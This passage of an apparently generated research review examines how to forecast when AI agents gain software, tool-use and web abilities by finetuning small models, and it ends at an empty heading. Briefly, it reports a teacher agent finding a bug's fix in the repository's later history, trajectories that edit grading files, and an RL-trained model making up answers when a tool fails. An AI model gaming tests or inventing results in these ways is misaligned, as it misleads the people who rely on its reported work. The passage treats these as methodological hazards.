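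The three opening steps help as well. Without them, the same model solved 24% of the sample instead of 33%, and MiMo-V2.5 solved 28% instead of 42%. ASAP is therefore a lenient test. That is fine for checking whether a model can act at all, but the prompted scores in a forecast have to come from runs under the forecast's own rules.

ASAP also gives some evidence on what later training adds. MiMo-V2.5's base version ran tests in 77% of its attempts and explicitly submitted its work in 27%. The fully trained version ran tests in nearly 100% and submitted in 89%, and it solved 74% of the tasks. Qin and colleagues conclude that base models already have several parts of an agent's workflow and that later training makes them more reliable. The two versions used different scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference. The result is encouraging for finetuning forecasts, at least with base models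 as strong as MiMo-V2.5, but it doesn't show that finetuning could do as much for a model that lacks those parts of the workflow.

### A pass/fail procedure

These tests suggest a procedure that starts with the checks that need the fewest resources. In the example, the benchmark has 500 software tasks and the threshold is ten solved tasks, as before.

| Check | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 243 APTBench questions on the next step of a bug fix | Clearly better than guessing: at least 73 right if there are four options |
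| Valid actions | 100 tasks in an ASAP-style scaffold, in two text formats | At least 90% of actions valid in the better format |
| Carrying on | The same 100 runs | At least 10 runs end in a patch that can be applied |
| Pre-onset | All 500 tasks under the forecast's own rules | Fewer than 10 solved |
| Pilot | Finetune the strongest small model and a clearly weaker one on all the training data | Both solve at least 10 of the 500 |

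The thresholds for valid actions and applicable patches are judgment calls. The second-stage checkpoint of Qin and colleagues' own model would meet both but fail the pre-onset check, because it already solved 10% of the tasks.

A model that fails only on valid actions is worth another try, since format is easy to teach. In one such model, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97% between the first and second stages, without any trajectories in its training data. A model that fails on planning or can't continue a task is less promising, and the forecaster should look for a stronger one. If a model fails the pre-onset check, the benchmark is too easy for it.

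The pilot is the decisive check, and it needs only two finetuning runs, whereas Snell and colleagues used 104 for GSM8K. If both models score at the floor, the forecaster should wait for stronger models or get better training data. If only the stronger model scores above the floor, the forecaster may still have too little information to estimate how steeply scores rise as loss falls.

### Choosing a scale axis

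The small models also need a common measure of scale. Parameter count is a poor choice across families, and even within some. In *AgentFloor*, the 14B Ministral model did worse than the 8B one in every tier. Training compute doesn't account for better data or methods. That leaves pretraining loss, which works well within one family but is hard to compare between families.

One problem is that loss is averaged per token, and models use different tokenizers to split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total error of 500 nats. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their losses are 2.0 and 2.5 nats per token. That gap is five times the error that Snell and colleagues allow in a successful forecast. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes instead gives both models a loss of 0.5 nats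 per byte.

The choice of text also matters, because the first OpenLLaMA series had its true MMLU onset at 1.814 nats on one measure of loss and 2.226 on C4. A forecaster who combines model families has to measure every model's loss per byte on the same held-out text. Even then, loss may not rank similar models correctly. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, note that perplexity (the exponential of the loss) tracks performance as models grow, but that its predictive value among models of the same size is unclear.

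Agent data in pretraining causes a deeper problem, because it may improve a model's agentic ability while barely changing its general ability. Developers increasingly add such data late in pretraining, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) offers an open recipe for doing so. In Qin and colleagues' own model, trajectories first entered the training data in the third stage, and the success rate rose from 10% to 27%. Over the last third of that stage, the success rate rose by 4.35 points while the average on general benchmarks changed by 0.09. The third stage also trained the model on longer texts, so the trajectories may not account for the whole increase. Whatever the cause, an axis based on general text could miss most of such a change.

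Under the emergence law, trajectories in the pretraining data act like uncounted finetuning examples. In the invented example, the prompted onset is at 1.83 nats. If the next model's pretraining data contained the equivalent of 500 finetuning examples, the onset would move to about 2.19 nats, and a much weaker model than forecast would have the ability.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt propose finetuning all models on the same task data before comparing them, and find that instances of emergence largely vanish as a result. This makes comparisons between model families fairer, but it doesn't help someone forecasting when a model will have the ability without finetuning, because it removes the difference they are trying to predict. It is safer to use small models with the same pretraining recipe as the larger one, and not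 to mix checkpoints from before and after agent data entered pretraining.

Pooling families can also break the law's assumption that all models share one slope. Under that assumption, the same finetuning should add the same number of points to every model past its onset. Qin and colleagues finetuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples. The two weakest gained about 12 points on SWE-bench Verified and the two strongest about 3, though the models' order stayed the same. The comparison isn't exact, because ASAP had given the base models a head start. Perhaps the stronger models had already learned much of the finetuning material from agent data in pretraining.

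### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, the leading AI companies began to argue about using loss to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common metric for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post at length. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

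oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists them. Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward successful outputs. Developers can shift the number by changing the training setup or the format of the test. And a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

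The objection about reinforcement learning matters most for forecasting. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports, based on Kaplan's figures, that GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, both have a loss of about 0.904 nats. Yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. According to oaoage, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, and scores 137.

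All of this is consistent with an emergence law for prompted base models, which haven't gone through reinforcement learning. But a company that trains its base model to act as an agent may release a system that solves the benchmark well before a prompted base model could. For someone worried about a dangerous ability, the forecast onset is therefore closer to a latest date than a best guess. Manipulation is less of a problem for an independent forecaster, who can choose the test text. The effect of a cap on developers is a policy question.

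### Finding models that are still pre-onset

A backtest needs small models below the onset and larger ones above it, preferably from the same family. Small models below the onset are getting hard to find on current agentic benchmarks. All six base models in the ASAP table are past it. Their lowest score on SWE-bench Verified is 4.0%, or about 20 of the 500 tasks. If removing the three opening steps cut that by a third, as it did for MiMo-V2.5, about 13 would remain, still above the threshold of ten. The untuned baseline in *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* also already scores 5%.

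Older checkpoints are one option, but few model families publish them. OpenLLaMA and Pythia do, but their models can read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, which is too few for a software trajectory. APTBench's questions on the next step of a bug fix start at around 32,000 tokens. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. The newer OLMo models with longer context windows look like better candidates, though they would have to go through the checks above.

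Forecasters can use a model family with several finished sizes instead of checkpoints, as in the APPS forecast, which used LLaMA 2. But companies often don't release their larger base models. Qwen3's 32B dense and 235B base models are not public, so outsiders can't use them to verify a forecast made with the smaller ones. Developers are in a much better position because they have all their own checkpoints; Qin and colleagues could test nine from one run.

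The alternative is to use harder tasks. Most public models of up to 32 billion parameters fail the long-planning tasks in *AgentFloor*, but there are only five of these tasks, which is too few for a forecast. Some larger model with an available base version must also be able to solve the harder tasks, because otherwise the forecast can't be backtested.

Keeping only the tasks that the small models failed makes a benchmark harder, but their score of zero on those tasks is a false floor, because some of the failures were bad luck. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 7.4% of SWE-bench Verified in an average ASAP run and 12.3% when it had two tries at each task. If a forecaster kept only the tasks that the model failed in one run, it would solve about 5% of them in the next run without any improvement. Anyone who selects tasks this way should use several runs to choose them and fresh runs to measure the floor.

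## Choosing the agent training examples and how many to use

The benchmarks that Snell and colleagues used came with thousands of questions and answers to train on. An agentic benchmark usually supplies tasks and a grader but no examples of an agent doing the tasks. The forecaster therefore has to produce the training data, and how they do so can change the forecast.

### What one training example contains

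For an agent, one finetuning example is a whole trajectory. A stronger model, called the teacher, usually produces it by attempting the training tasks in the scaffold. The forecaster keeps only the successful attempts, a procedure called rejection sampling. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) trained web-research agents this way. It discarded malformed trajectories, then those with wrong answers, and finally those that were repetitive or strayed from the goal.

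The small model then learns to reproduce the agent's part of each trajectory. In slightly simplified notation, the loss that Wu and colleagues minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid c,\, x_{<i})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the trajectory, $c$ is the task description, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that token, given everything before it. The mask $m_i$ is 1 for tokens in the agent's thoughts and actions and 0 for tokens in observations. The observations stay in the model's context, but how well the model predicts them doesn't affect the loss. Without the mask, much of the training could go into imitating test logs and web pages, which the environment supplies anyway.

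In the pylint repair, the model would learn to write the search command but not the 24 matches that came back. It would also learn to repeat the failed search, because it is trained to reproduce every agent token in a successful trajectory. A forecaster could mask such mistakes from the loss too.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, finetuned models in two stages without filtering for success. The first stage used 300,000 trajectories in which the teacher could read and edit code but not run it, so no test could confirm the fixes. The second used 13,200 trajectories with working test environments, but the researchers kept the failures because the set was small. They did remove trajectories that changed no code, ran out of steps or edited the files used for grading.

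### What D should count

On a multiple-choice exam, $D$ is the number of questions, but a set of agent trajectories can be measured by the number of trajectories, distinct tasks or tokens. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 491 successful trajectories, which covered only 294 distinct tasks. At about 19,000 tokens per trajectory, the set contained roughly 9.3 million tokens.

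The way of counting $D$ matters because the emergence law uses its logarithm. Suppose a forecaster has 8,000 trajectories of 20,000 tokens each, two for each of 4,000 tasks, and makes smaller sets by dropping trajectories at random. Few tasks appear twice in a small set, so the number of distinct tasks falls more slowly than the number of trajectories. The table shows three fits of the same law to the onsets from the earlier invented example, one for each way of counting.

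| Training set | Trajectories | Distinct tasks | Tokens | Onset (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 | 484 | 10 million | 2.19 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 1,750 | 40 million | 2.38 |
| Full | 8,000 | 4,000 | 160 million | 2.61 |
| Five examples in a prompt | 5 | 5 | 100,000 | to be forecast |
| *Forecast onset (nats)* | *1.83* | *2.08* | *1.78* | |

All three laws fit the three onsets exactly, but counting tasks instead of trajectories moves the forecast by a quarter of a nat, because the full set has about eight times as many tasks as the small one but sixteen times as many trajectories. The prompted scores would be evidence against the task-based law, since it implies that the checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 nats should already solve about 4% of the benchmark. Counting tokens moves the forecast by only 0.05 nats, provided the forecaster also converts $D_0$. Leaving $D_0$ at 5 in a law fitted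 to tokens gives a forecast of 1.58 nats.

Pan and colleagues tested whether it helps to include several trajectories for the same task. They trained on random subsets of the trajectories, on subsets with one trajectory per task, and on subsets built up one repository at a time. The three kinds of subset worked about equally well at similar sizes, and training on all 491 trajectories worked better than training on the 294 without repeats. A second solution to the same task therefore helps, at least in a set this small. But too many repeats tilt the data towards easy tasks, which the teacher solves most often. In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues found that keeping two trajectories per task worked slightly better than keeping all of them. *SWE-smith* (2025) keeps at most three per task.

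For a forecast, the simplest solution is to use one trajectory per task, so that the two counts are always equal. The forecaster should also report the average trajectory length, because agent examples vary so much.

The length of the examples also affects the end of the forecast where the model is prompted rather than finetuned. Five examples of 20,000 tokens fill 100,000 tokens of the prompt before the agent starts work, and many base models can't read that much. A prompt with one worked trajectory gives $D_0 = 1$. With no examples, $D_0$ would be 0 and its logarithm undefined, so 1 is the natural substitute.

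### Designing the training sets

Suppose the forecaster has 4,000 training tasks with one trajectory each. Halving the set repeatedly gives 2,000, 1,000, 500, 250 and 125. If the strongest small model reaches the threshold of ten solved tasks with 250 examples but not with 125, the forecaster should add sizes such as 180 and 350, since these are the closest to the prompted case. Each size below the full set needs two independent random draws, as in Snell and colleagues' design.

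Training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so all fifteen runs together take only about three times as long as the run on the full set. Testing may well take more computing than training, because testing fifteen finetuned versions of one checkpoint on a 500-task benchmark takes 7,500 attempts.

Finetuning on a small set can fail because the model gets too few updates. Ludwig and colleagues update the parameters after every 32 examples and go through the data up to three times, so 4,000 examples give at most 375 updates and 125 examples give at most about twelve. A forecaster should therefore try more passes over the small sets before concluding that they contain too little data.

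The training and test tasks also have to come from different repositories, or different websites for web tasks. In *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) excluded every repository in SWE-bench Verified from their training data. They warn that training and testing on the same repository can inflate scores even when the tasks differ, because the model has seen some of the code and changes to one project resemble each other. *SWE-Next* (2026) also keeps its training repositories separate from SWE-bench. In a forecast, this leakage would also distort the slope of the emergence law, since larger training sets contain more of the leaked material.

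The teacher can also cheat by looking up the developers' fix in the code repository's history, if that history runs past the date of the bug. Rejection sampling would keep such a trajectory because its patch passes the tests. Ludwig and colleagues prevented this by deleting all later commits, branches and tags before the teacher started.

### How scores rise with more data

Zeng and colleagues built 10,169 runnable, checkable tasks from 146,568 proposed code changes. Teacher models produced 8,209 usable successful trajectories on these tasks. Finetuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the trajectories raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 6.4% to 38.0%. The score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of trajectories, with no sign of levelling off. In the emergence law, a linear relationship corresponds to $\alpha = 1$.

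Ludwig and colleagues finetuned a 14-billion-parameter model on execution-free data from different numbers of code changes. Its score rose from 42.1% with 4,000 changes to 49.1% with 150,000, or about 1.3 percentage points per doubling, with the fastest gains below 32,000. They list the finished model at 54.5%, so the curve's shape is more useful than its exact values.

Three groups finetuned the same 32B model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold:

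| Training data | Trajectories | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.4–7.0% |
| Pan and colleagues | 491 | 20.6% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 8,209 | 38.0% |
| Ludwig and colleagues, second stage only | 13,200 | 55.7% |
| Ludwig and colleagues, both stages | about 313,000 | 62.2% |

Between the sets of 491 and 8,209 trajectories, the score rises by about 4.3 points per doubling. At that rate, 13,200 trajectories would give about 41%, but Ludwig and colleagues got 55.7%. The quality of the data and the training method evidently mattered much more than the extra 5,000 trajectories. Their teacher model solves 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and they trained on up to 128,000 tokens of context, compared with 32,000 for Zeng and colleagues. We can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

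The 32B model solved at least 32 of the 500 tasks before any finetuning, so it was already past the threshold of ten and these curves don't show where an onset lies. They do help in choosing the range of $D$. They suggest that agents can gain from thousands of examples, but also that very large sets are unreliable for estimating the onset, because real scores level off and the emergence law has no ceiling. Weighting the small sets more heavily reduces this problem, and leaving out the very large ones avoids it.

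### The 78 examples of LIMI

A result in *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these curves. A model finetuned on 78 chosen trajectories reached 73.5% on AgencyBench, while the same model finetuned instead on 10,000 examples from another dataset reached 47.8%. *LIMI* concludes that agentic ability comes from careful selection of examples rather than quantity.

Much of this is due to the starting model, GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters and already scored 45.1% on AgencyBench. It was far past the onset and needed only to improve skills it had. The same 78 examples raised the smaller GLM-4.5-Air from 17.0% to 34.3%, still below the untuned GLM-4.5. Neither result shows that 78 examples could raise a pre-onset model's score above the floor.

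But a strong starting model can't be the whole explanation, because three other datasets did little for GLM-4.5 or made it worse. One with 7,610 examples lowered its score to 36.7%, and one with 260 lowered it to 29.2%. The 78 examples matched the test more closely. Four doctoral students had worked with GPT-5 on each task until it succeeded, using the same command-line tool that Xiao and colleagues used to run AgencyBench. LIMI beat GLM-4.5 by 28 points on AgencyBench, but on seven other tests its average lead was 3.4 points with that tool and about one point without it.

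The benchmark also has only ten multi-part tasks, and their subject matter overlaps with the training data. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their training queries with a job that builds a Gomoku game in five stages, and building that game is also one of the test tasks. They based many of the research queries on published papers, including their own paper on how well models follow people's changing mental states, and another test task uses that paper's dataset. These overlaps don't establish that any test task was in the training set, but the training and test data weren't split by source.

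Counting examples rather than tokens also exaggerates the contrast. LIMI's trajectories average 42,400 tokens, so 78 of them contain about 3.3 million tokens, more than a third as many as the 491 trajectories of Pan and colleagues. For forecasting, the main lesson from LIMI is that two datasets with the same $D$ can have opposite effects, so every training set in a forecast has to be a random sample from the same pool.

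### Teacher effects

Even one pool can mix teachers of very different strength. Zeng and colleagues used eight, whose success rates on the training tasks ranged from about 4% to 20%, and added their trajectories as the dataset grew. If a forecaster built larger training sets by following the order of collection, the teachers would change along with $D$, and the curve would combine the two effects. Drawing examples at random removes this trend, but a small set may still come mostly from a weak teacher. Weak teachers probably also contribute easier tasks, because rejection sampling keeps only the tasks they solve.

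Using one teacher with fixed settings avoids this. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) collected its trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2 alone and ran the same procedure on two older task collections to compare the tasks without changing the teacher.

A single teacher still limits what the small model can learn. The 32B model that Ludwig and colleagues trained only on execution-free data scores 57.5%, and their teacher scores 59.4% when it can't run code. Some of the levelling off at large $D$ may therefore come from the student approaching its teacher's score.

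Adding data from a worse source can make a model perform worse. Pan and colleagues had their finetuned 32B model generate 868 successful trajectories, then trained the original model on these together with the 491 from the teachers. Its score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

A teacher model can also be a poor match for the student. Wu and colleagues compared training on short reasoning from GPT-4o with training on long reasoning from a specialised reasoning model. In the smaller of their two ordinary models, the long reasoning raised the share of invalid attempts from 0.65% to 21%, often because the model repeated itself until it ran out of context. A forecaster who used such a teacher would find a later onset for small models than their skills warrant.

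### Learning the format instead of the skill

Finetuning may raise a score just by teaching the model to write valid commands and submit its work. Results for the 14B model of Pan and colleagues give a rough estimate of this effect. Before finetuning, 44.9% of the model's attempts changed no code, and it solved 4.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Afterwards, 14.5% of attempts changed no code, and it solved 16.4%. Among attempts that did change code, the success rate rose from about 7% to 19%. If finetuning had only made the model change code more often, and that success rate had stayed at 7%, the score would have reached about 6%. Most of the gain must have come from better edits, although that could include habits such as checking a fix before submitting it.

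This estimate isn't possible for a model that never succeeds before finetuning. One alternative is to finetune it on the same number of failed trajectories from the same teacher. If its score rises as much as it does with successful ones, the model is probably learning format and routine from the data.

The constant $\Delta$ in the emergence law doesn't solve this problem, because it adds the same number of points to every finetuned model. Writing valid commands can greatly help an agent that is able to find the bug, but it doesn't help one that isn't. It is better to give the prompted models enough help with the format that they would learn little more about it from finetuning.

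### Skills that stay in the training environment

Agents can also learn habits that work only with the tools they trained on. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks in a simulated environment with map queries and simple calculations, until it did well on tasks of the same kind. They then changed the environment in different tests. In one, a tool kept its name but its description included an instruction not to use it. In another, the agent received an instruction from the environment to switch to a different tool.

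The imitation-trained model's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points in the first test and 45 in the second, while the untrained model's fell by 30 and 8.5. The imitation-trained model often ignored the message and carried on as if the original tool had worked. It refused only 0.2% of tasks that a broken tool had made impossible, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model.

This can distort a forecast because the small models are trained and tested in one scaffold, while the larger model gets only a prompt. If the finetuned scores depend on memorized tool names, the fitted onsets reflect that scaffold and not the ability. Renaming the tools and rewording their descriptions at test time would show whether the scores depend on them. Lv and colleagues reduced the problem by altering 30% of the training trajectories, adding unexpected errors, renamed tools and impossible tasks. The two losses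 of accuracy then shrank to about 4 and 5 points.

Some skills do transfer between programming languages. Ludwig and colleagues trained only on Python, yet their 32B model solved 44.1% of a benchmark in other languages. When trained on just the 13,200 second-stage trajectories, it solved 30.8%. The 300,000 execution-free examples therefore added 13.3 points in other languages but only 6.5 on the Python benchmark, perhaps because they covered a much wider range of projects.

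### If reinforcement learning replaced imitation

With reinforcement learning, the small model would learn from its own attempts instead of from a teacher, which would remove the teacher's limit. But the forecaster would need an automatic grader and a working environment for every training task. $D$ would also be harder to define, because both the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each could vary between runs.

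The main difficulty is that a pre-onset model rarely succeeds. The method that Wu and colleagues use makes a group of attempts at each task and gives each attempt an advantage, which determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages it:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the method skips the task. With sixteen attempts per task, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would learn from only about 1.6% of tasks, while one that succeeds 5% of the time would learn from more than half. Imitation doesn't have this problem, because the teacher supplies the successful attempts.

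When Wu and colleagues skipped imitation and trained a 32B reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, it reached only 5% on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, even with three attempts per question. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised their ordinary models' success rate on one attempt to about what it had been with three. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes solve, so it would help a model that solves a few tasks but might not help one that solves none.

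The resulting skills might be less tied to the training environment. In tests by Lv and colleagues, a model trained by reinforcement learning coped better with renamed tools and followed instructions to switch. But it failed when the tools had to be used in reverse order. When a tool broke permanently, it often acknowledged the error and then made up an answer.

A forecaster could train the small models by imitation first, then with a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, which would be closer to how companies build agents. This might lift more of the small models above the threshold. But the emergence law would need a new backtest, because Snell and colleagues fitted it only to models trained on examples. The onset may not move with the logarithm of $D$ in the same way when a model learns from its own attempts.

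## What has been found on agentic tasks

Only one published study appears to have fitted an emergence law to an agentic benchmark, and its abstract reports no test on a larger model. There is more evidence that finetuning can raise small agents' scores from near zero, but nearly all of it comes from teams trying to build better agents rather than forecast when abilities will emerge.

No one seems to have followed up with web, tool-use, terminal or research tasks. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways to forecast from models that score near zero, and the only finetuning method it lists is the one by Snell and colleagues. It leaves long agentic tasks to future work.

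### The SWE-bench study

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, a 2025 workshop paper, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B on different amounts of data and fitted an emergence law to their SWE-bench scores. Finetuned models solved up to 44% of the tasks, compared with 5% for an untuned baseline. The root mean square error of the fit was 2.22 for Llama and 1.02 for Qwen, presumably in percentage points, and the R² values were 0.95 and 0.99.

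A score of 44% is believable for models of this size, since the 14B model that Ludwig and colleagues finetuned scored higher. The close fits suggest that agentic scores can rise smoothly with the amount of data, which was not obvious because a single wrong step can ruin a trajectory.

The two error measures together show roughly how spread out the scores were. R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the scores. If both measures describe the same points, the scores had a standard deviation of about $2.22/\sqrt{0.05}$ for Llama and $1.02/\sqrt{0.01}$ for Qwen, both about 10 points. Scores spaced evenly from 5% to 44% would have a standard deviation of about 11, so the fits probably cover much of the rise in scores, and not just the few points above the floor that matter most for locating an onset. Almost any smooth curve that rises with the data will have a high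 R² when scores are that spread out.

The abstract mentions no check against a stronger prompted model, so none of this is a backtest. It says only that tracking smaller models "may allow us to predict the performance of larger models". Meta had already released Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters, so larger models were available for a check. But a single 8B checkpoint couldn't have produced a forecast for them, and Qwen3 14B can't serve as a second data point because it belongs to another family.

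It is also doubtful that both models were pre-onset. A score of 5% means solving 25 tasks on SWE-bench Verified or about 115 on the full benchmark, both well above the threshold of ten. *Klear-AgentForge* lists untuned Qwen3 8B at 9.8% on SWE-bench Verified and untuned Qwen3 32B at 23.0%, both with reasoning before answering. Qwen3 14B should score between them, so if it is the 5% baseline, the scaffold or the prompt probably lowered its score.

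The abstract also doesn't give the sizes of the training sets, the source of the training examples or the scaffold, or state whether the training and test repositories overlapped. An overlap would undermine the results most, because it could produce both the high scores and the smooth rise.

### Several model sizes trained on the same data

Studies that train several models on the same agent data can test the law's assumption that all models share one slope. If a model is already past its prompted onset, finetuning on $D$ examples should add

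$$A\,[E(D)-E(D_0)]$$

points, whatever the model's own loss. A pre-onset model should gain less, because it uses up part of the shift just getting to the point where its score starts to rise.

SWE-Lego, a finetuning recipe that Tao, Chen and colleagues published in 2026, comes close to this pattern. They finetuned Qwen3 8B and 32B on 18,000 checked trajectories from a mixture of real and synthetic tasks, and ran the models in the OpenHands scaffold. The 8B model reached 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified and the 32B model 52.6%. Those are gains of 32 and 30 points over the untuned scores in *Klear-AgentForge*. The untuned scores may come from a different scaffold, so the agreement between the two gains is only rough. With reasoning switched off, the untuned 32B model scores 18.8%, and using that score as the baseline makes its gain 34 points.

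Two other comparisons don't fit the emergence law, which can't produce a larger gain for the weaker model. In *Klear-AgentForge*'s own tests, 8B models gained more than 32B models, and the weakest base models that Qin and colleagues finetuned gained about four times as many points as the strongest. The most likely reason is that the strong models were approaching a ceiling on scores, which the law doesn't include. If so, the law could still hold near the floor, but none of these comparisons tests it there, since even the untuned 8B model in *Klear-AgentForge* solves about 49 of the 500 tasks.

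The method also requires measuring how the onset moves back as the training data shrinks. SWE-Lego's two scores don't show this because both come from one full training set.

### When the floor is a matter of format

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest apparent shift. Yu and colleagues finetuned three base models in the same way, each on 16.8 billion tokens from one collection. Afterwards, Nemotron 3 Nano solved 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron 3 Super 53.1% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 61.2%. According to Yu and colleagues, base models score near zero on such benchmarks before finetuning because they can't operate the tools.

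One of these three models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was already well past the onset before finetuning, although its results in an ordinary scaffold made it look pre-onset. Without finetuning, it solved 34% to 39% of the same benchmark in Qin and colleagues' ASAP scaffold, and 24% of a sample even without ASAP's opening steps.

An emergence law will be wrong about software skill if forecasters measure the prompted scores in a scaffold that base models can't operate. Strong models will score zero, and forecasters will mistake them for pre-onset ones. Finetuning then teaches the tool format, scores jump, and forecasters fit the jump as a shift in the onset of software skill, so their law would forecast when base models learn to use that scaffold.

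*MobileLLM-R2* gives a cleaner example, with a much weaker model, of how much agentic scores can depend on finetuning data. Meta trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model from scratch and compared different finetuning mixtures. The model scored 0.0% on SWE-bench Verified when finetuned only on long mathematical and coding solutions, 25.4% when finetuned only on agent trajectories, and 27.0% when finetuned on both.

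The score of zero came from a model trained only on long solutions, not from a prompted base model, and that training may have made it worse at working in short steps. The version trained on both kinds of data wrote a median of about 13,000 tokens per answer on competition mathematics, but only 210 per turn on SWE-bench Verified. The final recipe also used a very large amount of agent data, with 94,000 agent trajectories each repeated fourteen times and another 27,000 synthetic examples repeated three times. This shows that finetuning can raise a 2.5B model's score above zero, but the sets of a few hundred examples that a forecast depends on remain untested.

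*MobileLLM-R2* also reports that the choice of pretraining data affected how much agent training could achieve, and that adding the missing material during finetuning didn't close the gap. The emergence law describes the base model only by its loss. If two models have the same loss but respond differently to agent data, a law fitted to one will give the wrong onset for the other.

### Tool use, web research and terminal work

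*MobileLLM-R2* also comes closest to a working forecast for agents. It took a checkpoint every 50,000 steps of a pretraining run, gave each one the same further training, and measured how well it could call tools on the BFCL benchmark. It then fitted a formula that predicts this score from how the checkpoint did before the further training, using its results on 20 ordinary benchmarks and its improvement when allowed sixteen tries. The fit used only checkpoints from before step 500,000, but the formula also tracked the scores of later ones.

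This is a test on held-out models, which the SWE-bench study doesn't report. But it is an easy test, because the later checkpoints come from the same run as the earlier ones, and the goal was to predict when further pretraining would stop helping, not when an ability would first appear. The formula has 21 inputs but could only have been fitted to nine or ten checkpoints. It also predicts the score after training, whereas an emergence law has to predict the score of a model that is only prompted.

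Other work on tool use starts with models that already score above the floor. *AgenticQwen* (2026) raised Qwen3 8B's average on a set of tool-use tests from 23.8 to 47.4, and its 30B model with 3 billion active parameters reached 50.2. Both models improved over successive rounds of training, but each round changed the kind of data as well as the amount. Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, finetuned models on one function-calling dataset and aimed to predict how the models would rank.

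*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) provides the main evidence on web research. It describes AgentFounder, a series of agents made by continuing pretraining on agent data, and tests three sizes on a set of deep-research benchmarks, where an agent has to search many pages to answer a question. The 1B model averaged 20.4%, the 4B model 32.7% and the 30B model 48.9%. Scores rose by about 6 points for each doubling in size over both intervals, with no sign of a size at which they start to rise sharply.

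If the line continued downwards, the score would reach zero at roughly 100 million parameters. A model that small could hardly carry out a web search, so either the real curve bends somewhere below 1B or some of the questions can be answered without much searching. In both cases, the three scores provide little evidence about the onset. The same models' scores before agent training are also missing, so the shift due to that training can't be measured.

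He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, examined the amount of data more systematically. They trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on software, web, tool-use and mathematics tasks, and varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task separately. For each of these they fitted

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = K D^{-\alpha} + c$$

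where $D$ is the quantity they varied and $c$ is the part that more of it can't remove. On software tasks, the 8B model had an $\alpha$ of 0.39 for environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for attempts. At those values, a tenfold increase removes about 59%, 42% and 21% of the reducible part. The 4B model's exponents were 0.36, 0.21 and 0.09, and the differences are within the margins of error.

This mildly supports the idea that extra data works in much the same way at different scales. But the formula can't be used for a pre-onset model, since it again requires the logarithm of zero. He and colleagues also checked their results at a compute budget outside the fit, although they were predicting the best way to divide the budget among the kinds of data.

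Terminal tasks have the least evidence. *MobileLLM-R2* scored 5.2% on Terminal-Bench, slightly above the other small models in its comparison, which scored between 0% and 4.1%. There is no score for the same model without agent training.

| Task type | Evidence that finetuning moves the onset | Evidence of a correct forecast | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Fairly good with very large training sets: 0% to 25% for the 2.5B model in *MobileLLM-R2* | None; the one fitted law has no reported held-out model | Small training sets, and floors caused by format |
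| Tool use | Indirect: large gains in *AgenticQwen*, but from a score of 23.8 | Partial: *MobileLLM-R2* predicts later checkpoints after training | No prompted onset |
| Web research | Weak: three sizes, all at 20% or more | None | No scores before agent training, and one training recipe |
| Terminal work | Very weak: one small model at 5.2% | None | No comparison with and without agent data |

### What an adequate backtest would need

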